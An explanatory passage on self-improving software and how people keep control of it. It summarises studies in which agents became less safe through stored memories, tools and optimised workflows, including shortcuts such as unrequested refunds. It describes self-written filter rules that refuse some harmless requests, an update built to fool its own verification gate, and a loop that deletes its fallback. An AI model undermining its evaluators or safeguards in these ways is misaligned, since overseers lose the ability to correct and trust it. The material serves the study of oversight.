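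Engineers should also test the remedy by making it fail. They can corrupt the saved configuration, leave the operator's screen unanswered, or change the simulated world without updating the simulator that the system relies on. Benecchi and colleagues did not try that last test. For their robot, it would mean making the floor slippery in the simulated hospital but not in the system's own simulator. The robot would skid, but no repair would start because the system's simulator would still report a safe mission.

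## What happens when software rewrites its own way of adapting?

The remedies for unforeseen failures mostly change the managing system's knowledge. Some software can also rewrite its own adaptation logic, the rules it uses to decide how to adapt. This is called self-improvement, and it works as a second loop that monitors and adjusts the adaptation loop.

Suppose the heater controlled by a neural network accepts a new network only after it has passed 300 simulated scenarios. The second loop reviews a month of records and finds that the simulations take up most of the time between detecting a problem and fixing it. It cuts the suite to 100 scenarios, and later adaptations take about a third as long. This changes only how the heater chooses its next network.

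The idea predates today's language models. *Self-improving System Integration* (Bellman, Botev and colleagues, 2018) summarised five years of workshops on systems that keep improving how they fit together with other systems. In its blueprint, an observer and a controller adjust each system. A supervisor above them receives reports and can change the controller's goals, and the controller has a sandbox for planning.

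Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, describe the same structure for robots. A robot performs tasks with a set of trained models and other software, $M$. An improvement procedure $\Phi$ uses the accumulated records $D$ to change $M$, for instance by saving a successful movement as a reusable skill. It can also change itself, for instance by adopting a new test for which skills to keep. In simplified form, each generation $k$ produces the next:

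$$(M_{k+1}, \Phi_{k+1}) = \Phi_k(M_k, \Phi_k;\, D_{k+1})$$

Because $\Phi$ appears on both sides, a mistake in the procedure can affect how it judges its own successor.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) counts a change that the system keeps as self-improvement only if it alters how the system produces its next improvement. Most learning, including the heater's Q-learning, does not meet this test. Zhou and colleagues set a stricter test for robots. A revised procedure must produce better robots than the one it replaced, across different tasks, when both start from the same state with the same budget. They found no published robot that meets their full definition.

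### Why an old guarantee may not carry over

After the second loop has shortened the heater's test suite, the safety case's claim that every installed network passed the suite is still true. But passing 100 scenarios rules out only failure rates above about 3%, while passing the full suite ruled out rates above 1%. The test is even weaker if the second loop keeps the 100 scenarios that cause the fewest rejections, because it then discards the hardest ones and lets through networks that would have failed them.

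Zhou and colleagues ask which safety evidence remains valid after each change. Applied to the heater, their approach might give the following:

| Change | Evidence that may expire | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New learned controller | The measured share of hazards that the monitor catches | Controller and monitor together |
| New processing of the flow reading | The conditions under which set 9 is safe | Processed readings against a trusted flow meter |
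| New heating element | The 84.5 °C switching limit | Heating rate, stored heat and reaction time |
| New test in the analyser | Every argument that relies on a candidate having passed | The networks that the new test accepts |

Risk also adds up over repeated rewrites. If $V_k$ is a safety violation in round $k$, and its probability is at most $\delta_k$, then

$$\Pr(\text{any violation in } K \text{ rounds}) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta_k$$

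With a limit of 1% per round, 50 rounds could bring the total to 50%, or to about 39% if the rounds are independent. To keep the total under 5% however often the heater rewrites itself, engineers could allow 2.5% for the first round and halve the allowance each time. The tenth round may then add only about 0.005%, which is far too little to verify with 300 simulations. Zhou and colleagues note that each $\delta_k$ must be valid for the system as it is in that round, and that trials of rejected updates also carry physical risk.

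Some guarantees survive if the changes are restricted enough. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Fulton and Platzer in which a system revises its model, control logic and accompanying proof together. The guarantee holds as long as an accurate model remains among the candidates, and it does not extend to arbitrary rewrites.

### Software that assembles itself

An earlier and more limited approach builds software from small interchangeable components. Each component has a fixed interface, such as "store this item" and "fetch that item" for a cache, and several possible implementations. One web server built this way had 42 possible compositions, which differed in whether and how they cached and compressed pages. A learning algorithm tried compositions on live traffic, measured the response time, and used the results to estimate how well untried compositions with similar components would perform.

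To change composition, the software hot-swaps components. It loads the new component, transfers any stored data from the old one and unloads the old one while the program keeps running. Engineers usually test compositions A and B separately, but switching from A to B at the wrong moment can leave the program in a state that neither could have reached alone. Dana, a programming language made for hot swapping, has rules designed to make such mixed states very hard to create.

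Choosing among 42 tested compositions is ordinary adaptation, but the adaptation space becomes open-ended when the software also writes new components. The software can record the calls that a component receives, replay them offline against randomly altered versions of the code, and offer the fastest version to the running system. The danger depends on the component. A hash function decides where in a table to store an item, so one that always returns zero makes the table slow but still correct, whereas a faulty change to a sorting routine gives wrong answers. If the altered component belongs to the managing system, such as its planner, the software is rewriting its own adaptation logic.

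### Language models in the adaptation loop

Language models can now do some of the work in every stage of the MAPE-K loop. Li and colleagues list possible uses, most of them drawn from research outside self-adaptation. In monitoring, language models can turn free-text logs into structured data, detect anomalies and forecast measurements. In analysis and planning, they can read a component's documentation, suggest starting points for a search, or translate a description into a formal model that another tool can check. Several language models can also take different roles and discuss a plan. In execution, models that combine vision, language and action can control a robot's movements. Language models can also build and correct the knowledge that the stages share.

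Li and colleagues also describe planners that reflect on failures and save successful experiences as skills for later use. Such a planner can change its own adaptation logic without changing any code. A language model's decisions depend on its instructions and the notes it reads, so a new sentence in those notes can affect the next plan as much as a new line of code would in a conventional planner. Engineers who compare only versions of the code would miss the change. When a language model instead writes rule lists that a model checker must verify, it at least cannot change the acceptance test.

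### Agents that became less safe through experience

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what such changes do to safety. They studied agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, and examined four routes by which an agent can change:

- It retrains its model on data or tasks that it generated.
- It stores lessons from past tasks in memory.
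- It creates tools or adopts them from the internet.
- It rearranges its workflow, meaning the steps by which one or more models produce an answer.

On the first route, every model that trained itself on coding or planning tasks became less safe. The decline was gradual in a run of 200 training steps, with safety checked every ten steps. An agent that operates a computer lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

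The table shows results for memory and workflow. The mitigation for memory was an instruction to treat stored experience as a reference and decide independently. The mitigation for workflow was an instruction to pay attention to safety when combining answers.

| Test | Before | After | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
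| Memory: harmful shortcuts taken | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The mitigations recovered only about 20% to 38% of the losses in the table.

In the first two rows, a coding agent had worked on 50 ordinary software problems for three rounds and written down the strategies that helped, while its model's weights stayed the same. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the strategies from that of having more text to read, but an operator would face the same loss either way.

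The third row concerns shortcuts that had earned good ratings, such as giving refunds that nobody had asked for. For this test, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves, in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The 71.8% therefore measures how strongly such memories influence an agent, but not how often an agent would accumulate them. They also simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed shortly after it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Each check used only ten queries, so the size of the collapse is uncertain. Still, a monitor that expects gradual decline could miss a change this sudden.

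The workflow had gone through 20 rounds of optimisation for coding tasks. The winning version had a harmless-looking design that produced three answers independently and combined them. Its combining step tended to choose the more detailed answer, which is usually the more harmful one when the request is harmful.

Shao and colleagues measured a failure rate for tools, not a decline over time. Agents running on eight language models created a tool for one task and could reuse it in a similar second task, where they behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Some of the tools were flawed, and in other cases the agent used a sound tool carelessly. When agents considered adopting outside software with hidden malicious code, even the most cautious model refused only 7.28% of the time. An instruction to assess safety first raised the refusal rate to 69.0%.

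Newer work points in the same direction. *SEABench* (2026) compared self-evolving agents with non-evolving versions, using three base models and 3,435 attempts for each kind of agent. The evolving agents had 1,105 safety failures (32%), and the others had 833 (24%). This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the benchmark searches for situations in which self-evolution leads to failures, and *SEABench* cautions that these may not be representative. The non-evolving agents also failed often, so self-evolution added to an existing problem.

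*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also reports that safety declined, even when agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks. In its household tests, the agents completed these tasks and then received separate harmful instructions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes memory and tool evolution in its risk tests, following Shao and colleagues.

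*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) reports more encouraging results on mitigation. It studies agents that complete a task in an unsafe way and save the method as a skill. Its safeguard, SafeEvolve, blocks the spread of such skills, and a variant of it keeps agents nearly as useful as they are without the safeguard. The paper recommends safeguards at every point from writing a skill to reusing it. The memory instruction that Shao and colleagues tried acts only after the agent has stored the experience.

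### Safety rules that a system writes for itself

Self-improvement can also make software safer. In *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, Slater (2025) built a MAPE-K loop around a language model that would otherwise answer harmful requests. A filter checks each request against a list of rules, which is empty at first. If the request passes, the model writes an answer, and a separate language model judges it before the user sees it. If the judge finds the answer harmful, the system blocks it and another language model writes a new rule for the filter. Some rules look for patterns of words, and others measure how similar a request is to an earlier harmful one.

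Slater ran this system five times on the same 520 harmful requests. The table compares it with versions limited to one kind of rule and with Llama Guard 4, a fixed safety filter.

| Defence | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.88% | 43.08% |
| Both kinds of rule | 0.27% | 4.38% |
| Word patterns only | 0.19% | 5.00% |
| Similarity only | 0.38% | 0.00% |

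The judge accounts for most of the safety, and Slater acknowledges that few harmful answers would get through without any rules. The differences between the last three rows are tiny, since 0.19% is one request in 520 and 0.38% is two. The rules mainly save time. They take about 11 to 15 milliseconds to check, whereas the judge takes about a second, and on average they stopped 278 of the 520 requests before the model generated an answer. They also worked on new requests: when Slater froze the rules after 260 requests, they stopped 68.5% of the other 260, and the judge caught all but one of the rest.

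The 4.38% false refusal rate covers only the rules. In a separate test, the judge wrongly flagged 4% of harmless exchanges. If these errors are independent, the system would refuse about 8% of harmless requests, still far below Llama Guard's rate. But harmful requests are usually rare. If they make up 1% of 10,000 requests, the rules alone would stop about 53 harmful requests and refuse about 430 harmless ones.

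False refusals may also become more common over time, because the loop only adds rules, much as the simple adaptive controller could only raise its gain. One rule blocks requests for instructions on picking a lock, even from people locked out of their own homes. Operators can switch off individual rules. Slater warns that an attacker could exploit the loop by sending requests that provoke overly broad rules, but did not test such an attack. All the harmful requests were direct and came from a single collection, so the results don't cover disguised requests or long conversations that gradually lead to harm.

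### Keeping the evaluator outside the loop

Slater's loop can add rules, but it can't alter the judge. Zhou and colleagues argue more generally for keeping the judge separate from what it judges. Their improvement procedure contains a verifier that accepts or rejects updates and can itself change. If the verifier judged its own changes, it could learn to satisfy its own standard without the robot getting any better. They therefore add an independent evaluator, made up of tasks and a scoring rule that the improvement procedure cannot read, train on or modify. The evaluator scores the robots that result from each version of the verifier. The procedure must also be unable to change the safety requirements or disable the means of stopping the robot.

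The fallback needs the same protection, because the software can delete it without any attack. Suppose the heater's second loop scores better for using less memory. The heater has not used its cautious gain set for a year, so the loop deletes it. Zhou and colleagues allow changes to the implementation of a safeguard. For example, the second loop could propose faster code for the temperature monitor, but people outside the loop would set the 90 °C limit and the tests that the new code must pass.

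An evaluator can be separate from a system and still depend on what the system reports about itself. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) proposes an evaluator that runs on its own schedule and checks the state of the world, without access to the agent's account of its work. For the heater, the evaluator would read a second thermometer rather than a log entry recording that the water reached its setpoint.

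Separation alone can't make every judgement correct. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a limit for gates, which are programs that always stop and either accept or reject a proposed update. If the part that writes updates can predict the gate's behaviour, it can write an update that uses a copy of the gate to work out the verdict on itself. The update behaves badly if the verdict is "accept" and would have been a real improvement if the verdict is "reject", so the gate is wrong either way. A gate that never accepts a bad update must therefore reject some good ones.

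The proof applies to unrestricted programs, and a designer can avoid its assumptions. For example, a proposal of three heater gains cannot contain a copy of the gate. Designers can also hide the gate's tests, which makes its verdict harder to predict. The heater's switching limit holds for any controller, so it does not depend on the gate's verdict.

The case for an outside evaluator still rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Zhou and colleagues found mostly studies of single components, and little evidence on whether a system stays safe after repeated revisions of its improvement procedure. Shao and colleagues recommend similar measures, including tamper-proof logs, saved versions marked as safe, and tests before any update takes effect. They describe these measures as necessary but not sufficient.

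### When a fixed evaluator falls behind

A fixed evaluator can become outdated. If the heater's tests were written before anyone had a second tap on the same pipe, they may not include a sudden fall in flow. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that fixed tests make it easy to compare versions over time but miss new kinds of failure. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that a loop can't improve beyond the quality of its evaluator, and describes projects that let the evaluator evolve along with the system.

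The system can also optimise against a fixed evaluator without reading its tests. Suppose the second loop proposes 100 networks, each of which would handle 90% of real situations. The evaluator tests each one on a different random sample of 200 scenarios and reports the scores. By luck, the best score will be about 95%, and the loop will keep that network even though it is no better than the others. If the evaluator reused one sample, the loop could also train against those scenarios. Zhou and colleagues therefore require that once a result has influenced later updates, it no longer counts as untouched evidence in the final evaluation.

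Letting the system revise its own evaluator carries a different risk, because small changes can add up. If each new version agrees with the last on 99% of cases, the evaluator could disagree with the original on up to half of all cases after 50 revisions, even though no single revision looks alarming. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore calls for standards that people can test independently of the rule under revision. It also distinguishes authorised changes in goals from unauthorised drift, which means someone must have the authority to approve changes.

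Zhou and colleagues suggest a middle course in which people extend the evaluator from outside when new situations arise, then either retest earlier versions or compare all versions on a fixed subset of tests. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* similarly recommends keeping old tests and rescoring saved versions of the system. For example, suppose the old heater passes 270 of 300 scenarios, or 90%. People add 100 scenarios with sudden changes in flow, and a new version passes 340 of the 400, or 85%. The new version is better overall, because the saved old version passes only 312 of the 400, or 78%. But the new version passes only 258 of the original 300, or 86%, so it has become worse at conditions it used to handle while learning to handle sudden changes in flow.

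This comparison requires engineers to keep old versions and the simulator that ran them in working order. It also limits how often the software should rewrite itself. If the second loop revises the planner every night and people extend the tests every three months, about 90 versions can run before the tests include a new kind of failure.

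## How do people keep authority over a system that keeps changing?

If software can revise itself 90 times between two reviews, the people responsible for it need ways to overrule it in the meantime. For the hotel's maintenance manager, that authority means being able to see what the heater changed and why, limit what it may change, approve some changes in advance, reverse a change, and stop the heater.

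Two military organisations have made governability an official requirement for AI. The US Defense Department's 2020 AI principles call for systems that fulfil their intended functions, can "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and give people "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". NATO's 2021 principles are similar but add "appropriate human-machine interaction" and give disengagement and deactivation as examples of the steps people must be able to take. The Defense Department applied its principles to autonomous weapons in a 2023 directive, and NATO kept its own when it revised its AI strategy in 2024.

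Both definitions focus on detecting trouble and stopping the system. NATO's wording could cover reversing a change, but neither definition explicitly requires reversal or limits on what a system may change about itself. Both also concern unintended behaviour, but the manager may want to overrule a heater that is behaving as intended, such as one that picks expensive gains because its designers valued speed over cost.

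### Seeing what changed and why

Suppose the hotel's electricity bill rises in March. A log that records only the active gain set shows that the heater moved from set 4 to set 9, but not whether the water changed, the learned values changed or someone edited the goal. For each change, the managing system therefore also has to store the readings that triggered it, the version of the learned model, and the predicted and measured results. A provenance graph also records which data, people and programs contributed to each version of a model. Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, note that such graphs quickly become too complex to read, so people need a query language to search them.

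Records of this kind don't explain why a neural network preferred one option to another. XRL-DINE, a technique that Metzger and colleagues developed for this purpose, splits the learner's reward into parts and trains a separate learner on each. The system adds up their values and picks the option with the highest total. For the heater, the parts could be speed and electricity (the numbers are invented):

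| Gain set | Speed | Electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | −10 | 40 |
| 7 | 58 | −14 | 44 |
| 9 | 60 | −30 | 30 |

The heater picks set 7. Its speed score of 58 is much larger than any electricity score, but every set scores at least 50 for speed. XRL-DINE therefore subtracts the worst value in each column, which leaves set 7 with 8 points for speed and 16 for electricity. The manager can then see that electricity contributed more to the choice, and that speed alone would have led to set 9. XRL-DINE also marks the moments when the learner's choice was uncertain, so engineers don't have to read everything.

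Metzger and colleagues tested the technique by asking 54 software engineers, 82% of them students or researchers, eight single-choice questions about a simulated web application in which a learner added and removed servers and adjusted how much optional content each page showed. Using the XRL-DINE dashboard, the engineers answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with an expected 21% for random answers, and took 77 seconds per question. A third of the engineers got all eight right. As a group, they scored slightly lower, at 72%, on questions about why the learner had made one decision rather than another and how certain the decision was. Only 22 of the 54 had correctly answered all the control questions about the instructions, and those 22 scored 82%.

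The 2023 study had no comparison group because Metzger and colleagues thought engineers without the dashboard would have no realistic chance of answering the questions. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, since people can work out some answers from ordinary measurements. Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2024) addressed this in the journal version by giving the dashboard to only one of two groups, with 73 engineers in total. The 2023 questions tested whether engineers could find the learner's reasons, not whether they could spot a harmful decision in time to prevent it.

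Explanations can also make people too confident. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, showed people explanations of how a program played the video game Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to identify its goal. People did better than chance with only one of the four explanation methods. They were generally overconfident, and how well they thought they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. A manager's claim that she understood a change before approving it is therefore weak evidence that she did.

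Another kind of explanation describes a similar situation in which the learner would have chosen differently. The heater might report that it would have kept set 4 if the inflow had been at 6 °C instead of 2 °C. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared four ways of generating these counterfactual explanations for a simulated bike-sharing network. Three search through possible sequences of actions and averaged 35, 71 and 191 seconds per explanation. The fourth took less than a millisecond after about 16 hours of training, but 18% of its explanations broke basic constraints, such as by putting more bikes at a station than it can hold.

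The fast method trains on records of the learner's past choices, so it may still explain the old policy after the policy changes. If the heater's policy changed every night, the explanations would be up to date for only about eight hours a day.

### Setting limits and approving changes

People can limit which options the software may use, how often it may change them, or when. The hotel manager might lock out set 9, allow two changes a day, and forbid any change between 6 and 9 in the morning, when most guests shower. These limits have to be stored where the managing system can't edit them, and someone has to decide which parts of the system no change may affect. *Towards a Research Agenda for Understanding and Managing Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Weyns, Calinescu and colleagues, summarises Paola Inverardi's proposal to separate a system's core functions, which every change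 must preserve, from functions added for a particular situation. For the heater, the core would include the 90 °C limit.

When a change needs approval, the software has to hold it back, show the approver the evidence for it, and have a default for when nobody answers. Suppose the default is to change nothing. If set 9 is active when the manager goes on holiday and the water then warms up, the heater will keep using set 9 until someone approves a change, even though those gains are no longer known to be safe. One solution is to require approval only for installing set 9, and let the heater return to its cautious gains without approval, as an automatic fallback does.

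### Why going back may not restore the old behaviour

Reversing a change requires a saved version, which may behave differently once restored. Suppose the heater's neural network receives the water flow as the number of standard deviations above or below the recent average. When engineers saved the network, the average was 8 litres per minute and the standard deviation was 2, so a flow of 12 entered the network as 2. The average has since risen to 12. If the manager restores the network but not the old average, a flow of 12 enters as 0, and the network responds as it previously did to a flow of 8.

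Training data can gradually undo a reversal. Suppose a faulty thermometer corrupted a week of records, and the manager restores the learned values from before the fault. If the learner keeps training on the stored corrupted records, it will learn the same mistake again. If each update moves a value 10% of the remaining distance towards the value that fits those records, ten updates take it 65% of the way back to the wrong value, since $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$.

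Restoring a complete copy of the software can still fail if the environment has changed. In an example from Metzger and colleagues, a cloud operator replaces its physical machines with less powerful ones that use less energy, so adding a virtual server helps less than before. Suppose each virtual server used to handle 100 requests per second and now handles 70. A restored policy that runs ten servers for 1,000 requests per second will fall 300 short. Q-learning and similar methods usually try fewer new options as training goes on, so the shortage could last until someone makes the system explore again.

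A useful restore point contains the configuration, the learned model and its input processing, a list of records to exclude from training, and a description of the conditions in which that version worked. Because nobody can restore those conditions, the managing system should check an old version before installing it, just as it would a new one.

### Four kinds of stop

"Stop" can mean at least four different orders, and each leaves something different running.

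| Order | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the learning | Updates to the learned model | Choosing and installing gain sets |
| Freeze the adaptation | Changes of gain set | Heating with the present gains |
| Switch to the fallback | The learned behaviour | Heating with the cautious gains |
| Shut down | All heating | Nothing |

Freezing the learning makes sense while engineers investigate suspicious data. But it is the wrong command if bad data has already taught the learner that set 9 suits warm water, because the heater will keep choosing set 9 and no later experience can correct the mistake.

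Freezing the adaptation prevents further bad choices, but it also keeps the last choice in place. If set 9 is active when the order to freeze arrives, it stays active as the water warms up. The order can also arrive when the executor has written only two of the three new gains, which would leave the heater running on an untested mixture of old and new gains. The software therefore has to complete or undo any adaptation action in progress before it freezes.

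The fallback fails when it depends on the same broken part as the learned controller. If the thermometer reads 10 °C too low, the cautious gains can also overheat the water, though more slowly than the learned ones, so the manager has to cut the power.

Cutting the power can do damage too, since water standing in an unheated building in the northern town in January can freeze and burst the pipes. Cutting the power is also far more than the manager needs if the only complaint is the electricity bill, which locking out set 9 would reduce.

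The military definitions include disengagement and deactivation, which correspond roughly to the last two orders. Operators of a learning system need all four orders and a display that shows which one is in force. Without that display, a heater whose adaptation has been frozen looks the same as one that has had no reason to adapt.

### What practitioners worry about

The industry survey by Weyns and colleagues gives some idea of how much of this authority people keep in practice. Between November 2020 and July 2022, the researchers invited 355 practitioners. Of the 184 who responded, 100 had worked with concrete self-adaptive systems and answered the questions about risk. Most of these 100 kept people involved. Thirty-one worked mainly with partly automated solutions, 47 with a mix of partly and fully automated ones, and 19 with fully automated ones. One respondent described the arrangement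 as "fully-automated till first incident".

About half of the 100 participants said they faced risks at least sometimes when building these systems. In free-text answers, they named 66 risks. Incorrect functionality came up most often (7 times), followed by uncertainty in the environment (6), degraded performance (5) and higher costs (5). Loss of trust and control came up four times, but this category mixes two concerns. One participant feared losing manual control for the sake of automation, while another described customers who did not trust the system at first. Three more said that self-adaptation made a system harder to understand or repair. These counts are small and cover only the risks that came to mind, so they are weak evidence of how often things go wrong.

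Participants mostly tried to reduce the risks before release, through methods such as extensive testing (15 mentions) and rigorous design (8). Fewer mentioned monitoring the running system (6), human supervision (4), operational limits (2), or gradual roll-out or roll-back (2). Of the two who mentioned roll-out or roll-back, one gave a new system 10% of the traffic, then 20%, and so on, and the other restored earlier user profiles by hand.

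Supervision came up more often when participants were asked separately how they made sure they could trust their systems. Of the methods they named, 22 participants mentioned supervision, 58 extensive testing, and 3 formal verification. Some described supervision as temporary, to be reduced once the system had proved trustworthy. In another participant's system, users define every action the software may take, and the software decides only whether and when to take each one.

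A participant in the survey proposed that a managing system should learn from a user who keeps overriding it. This works well for someone who likes a cooler room, but it could unintentionally weaken people's authority. If the system treated the hotel manager's lock on set 9 as more training data, enough fast setpoint increases with set 9 could eventually outweigh the lock. Software that learns from preferences still has to obey orders, whatever it has learned.

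### Google's data-centre cooling

People gave up one of the five powers over the learned system that controls cooling in Google's data centres, but kept others. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and human operators decided whether to use them. DeepMind reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. But the operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could make the changes itself. By August 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres, which *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) described as a first for Google.

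*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that controls data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system discards low-confidence actions. It checks the best remaining ones against safety constraints that the operators have defined, then sends them to the data centre. The local control system there checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

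If the system violates a constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also exit AI control at any time, which returns the cooling to the conventional rules installed on site. The transfer is smooth to prevent sudden jumps in the equipment.

The operators no longer approved each action, but they could still limit the system or stop it. Google deliberately restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. The energy needed per unit of cooling was still 12% below the historical baseline at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. The earlier 40% was a maximum, so comparing it with these figures doesn't show how much the limits reduced the savings. One operator was amazed when the system learned to save energy by using winter weather to produce colder water than normal. He had not foreseen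 this change, but it stayed within limits that he and his colleagues controlled.

All of these results come from Google, and Gamble and Gao wrote only months after the launch. They don't report how often operators took back control or how often the system switched to its neutral state. Their account therefore can't show how well the limits work over several years, or whether operators who rarely run the cooling themselves can still do it well when they have to.

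### When decisions come too fast to judge

The operators' complaint about effort points to a general objection to human oversight. A system that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. With XRL-DINE, the engineers needed 77 seconds to answer one question. At that rate, an operator answering one question about each decision would spend more than six hours a day on them, and at the same accuracy would get about a quarter wrong. Someone who approves hundreds of harmless changes a day will probably stop reading them. Microsoft's overclocking agent decides once a second, too fast for a person to review each decision. Better explanations would only partly help, because the search-based counterfactuals take at least 35 seconds to generate, before anyone reads them.

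The usual answer is that people should control the limits and leave individual decisions to the software. The hotel manager can take a day to decide whether set 9 belongs on the list, even though the heater may install it in a fraction of a second. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for AI systems that run business operations. Dai and colleagues want designers to state which decisions the software may commit to and how people can override it. They would give a system more freedom only if each safety requirement has a measurable signal, a response prepared in advance and a named person who takes over. For the heater, the signal could be the number of seconds per day above 85 °C, the response could be to lock out the sets with large gains, and the person could be the maintenance manager. The framework is conceptual, so its value in practice still needs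 testing.

The reply is convincing for decisions that are too fast to review, but limits on single actions may not prevent a series of actions from causing harm. A participant in the industry survey warned that a sequence of acceptable automatic actions can cause a worse outage than the original problem. For example, an autoscaler that may remove only one server at a time can still go from 14 servers to 2 in twelve steps. People also have to limit the combined effect, for instance by allowing at most three removals an hour and never fewer than eight servers.

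Limits also have to apply to things people understand. For a neural network, these are its outputs and effects, such as heating power and water temperature, rather than its weights.

Someone still has to review some individual decisions to find out when the limits are out of date. The software could ask for help selectively. Metzger and colleagues describe a method in which a model checker treats the software, its environment and the operator as players in a game and works out when consulting the operator is worthwhile. Each consultation is a burden, so the software doesn't ask all the time.

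Another option is to review a random sample of decisions. At 77 seconds each, reviewing ten of the cooling system's decisions a day would take about 13 minutes. If 2% of decisions were bad and the reviewer recognised three quarters of the bad ones, the reviewer would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one within a week. The sample has to be random because a reviewer who looks only at decisions the learner marked as uncertain will miss the bad decisions it made with high confidence.

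## What do laws and standards require of systems that learn after release?

Regulators assess a product once, using evidence about the current version, but the product may then change itself in the thousands of buildings where it is installed. The main EU and US rules differ in whether they allow such changes and in what the maker must specify in advance.

| Rules | A learned change that the maker planned | A learned change that nobody planned |
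|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No new assessment | New assessment if the change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose |
| EU Machinery Regulation, safety functions | Allowed within limits that an outside body has assessed | Forbidden if it could create a hazardous situation |
| US medical devices | No new submission if the regulator has authorised the plan | New submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
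| US civil aircraft | Safety assurance for every new version | No accepted method for learning in flight |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, defines an AI system as one that works with some autonomy, infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A recital describes adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system change while in use. Because the definition says "may", it also covers a neural network frozen at release. The same recital excludes software that only carries out rules defined by people, so a water heater that reconfigures itself by picking gain sets according to its engineers' rules is not an AI system, even though it is self-adaptive.

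The demanding duties apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applications. Others are safety components of products that need an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, such as those on lifts and medical devices. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software used solely for performance optimisation or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

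A learner that only makes the heater faster looks like performance optimisation. If it can also choose gains that scald someone, its failure endangers health. If an independent monitor reliably cuts the power first, the learner's failure arguably doesn't, and the monitor becomes the safety component. (Many ordinary electric heaters would escape the high-risk rules anyway, because none of the listed laws requires an outside assessment of them.)

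Two of the Act's provisions deal with high-risk systems that keep learning. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop. The drones that trained on waiting times they had caused had such a loop, although lawmakers were probably more concerned with discrimination. Article 15 also mentions backup and fail-safe plans, but only as one possible way to make a system robust.

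Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law, after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43 exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The provider must also document how the system will stay compliant as it changes.

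It is hard to say how precisely the provider must determine a change. A list of ten gain sets clearly qualifies. Ranges for the three gains probably qualify too, if the documentation shows that every point inside them is safe. A heater that generates a new neural network and installs it after 300 simulations is a harder case, because the provider has fixed only a procedure. These cases correspond roughly to Types I to III in Diemert and Weber's scheme. The words "and its performance" suggest that the provider must at least bound how well any such network will work. The Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle the question.

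Article 14 requires that people be able to override or reverse a high-risk system's output and stop the system, but it does not explicitly require that they be able to reverse what the system has learned.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The Omnibus left the definition of an AI system and the provisions on continued learning unchanged, but it created a separate competence category for outside assessors who examine "AI systems that learn from their environment". A body competent to assess image recognition will therefore not automatically be allowed to assess these systems.

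Under the transition rules, a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk duties until the design changes significantly. The Omnibus doesn't settle whether a system that retrains itself every night has changed its design. An older recital treats a significant change as equivalent to a substantial modification, but that doesn't help much here, because a system that never went through a first assessment under the Act has no list of planned changes to compare the new version with.

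### Machines that change their own safety functions

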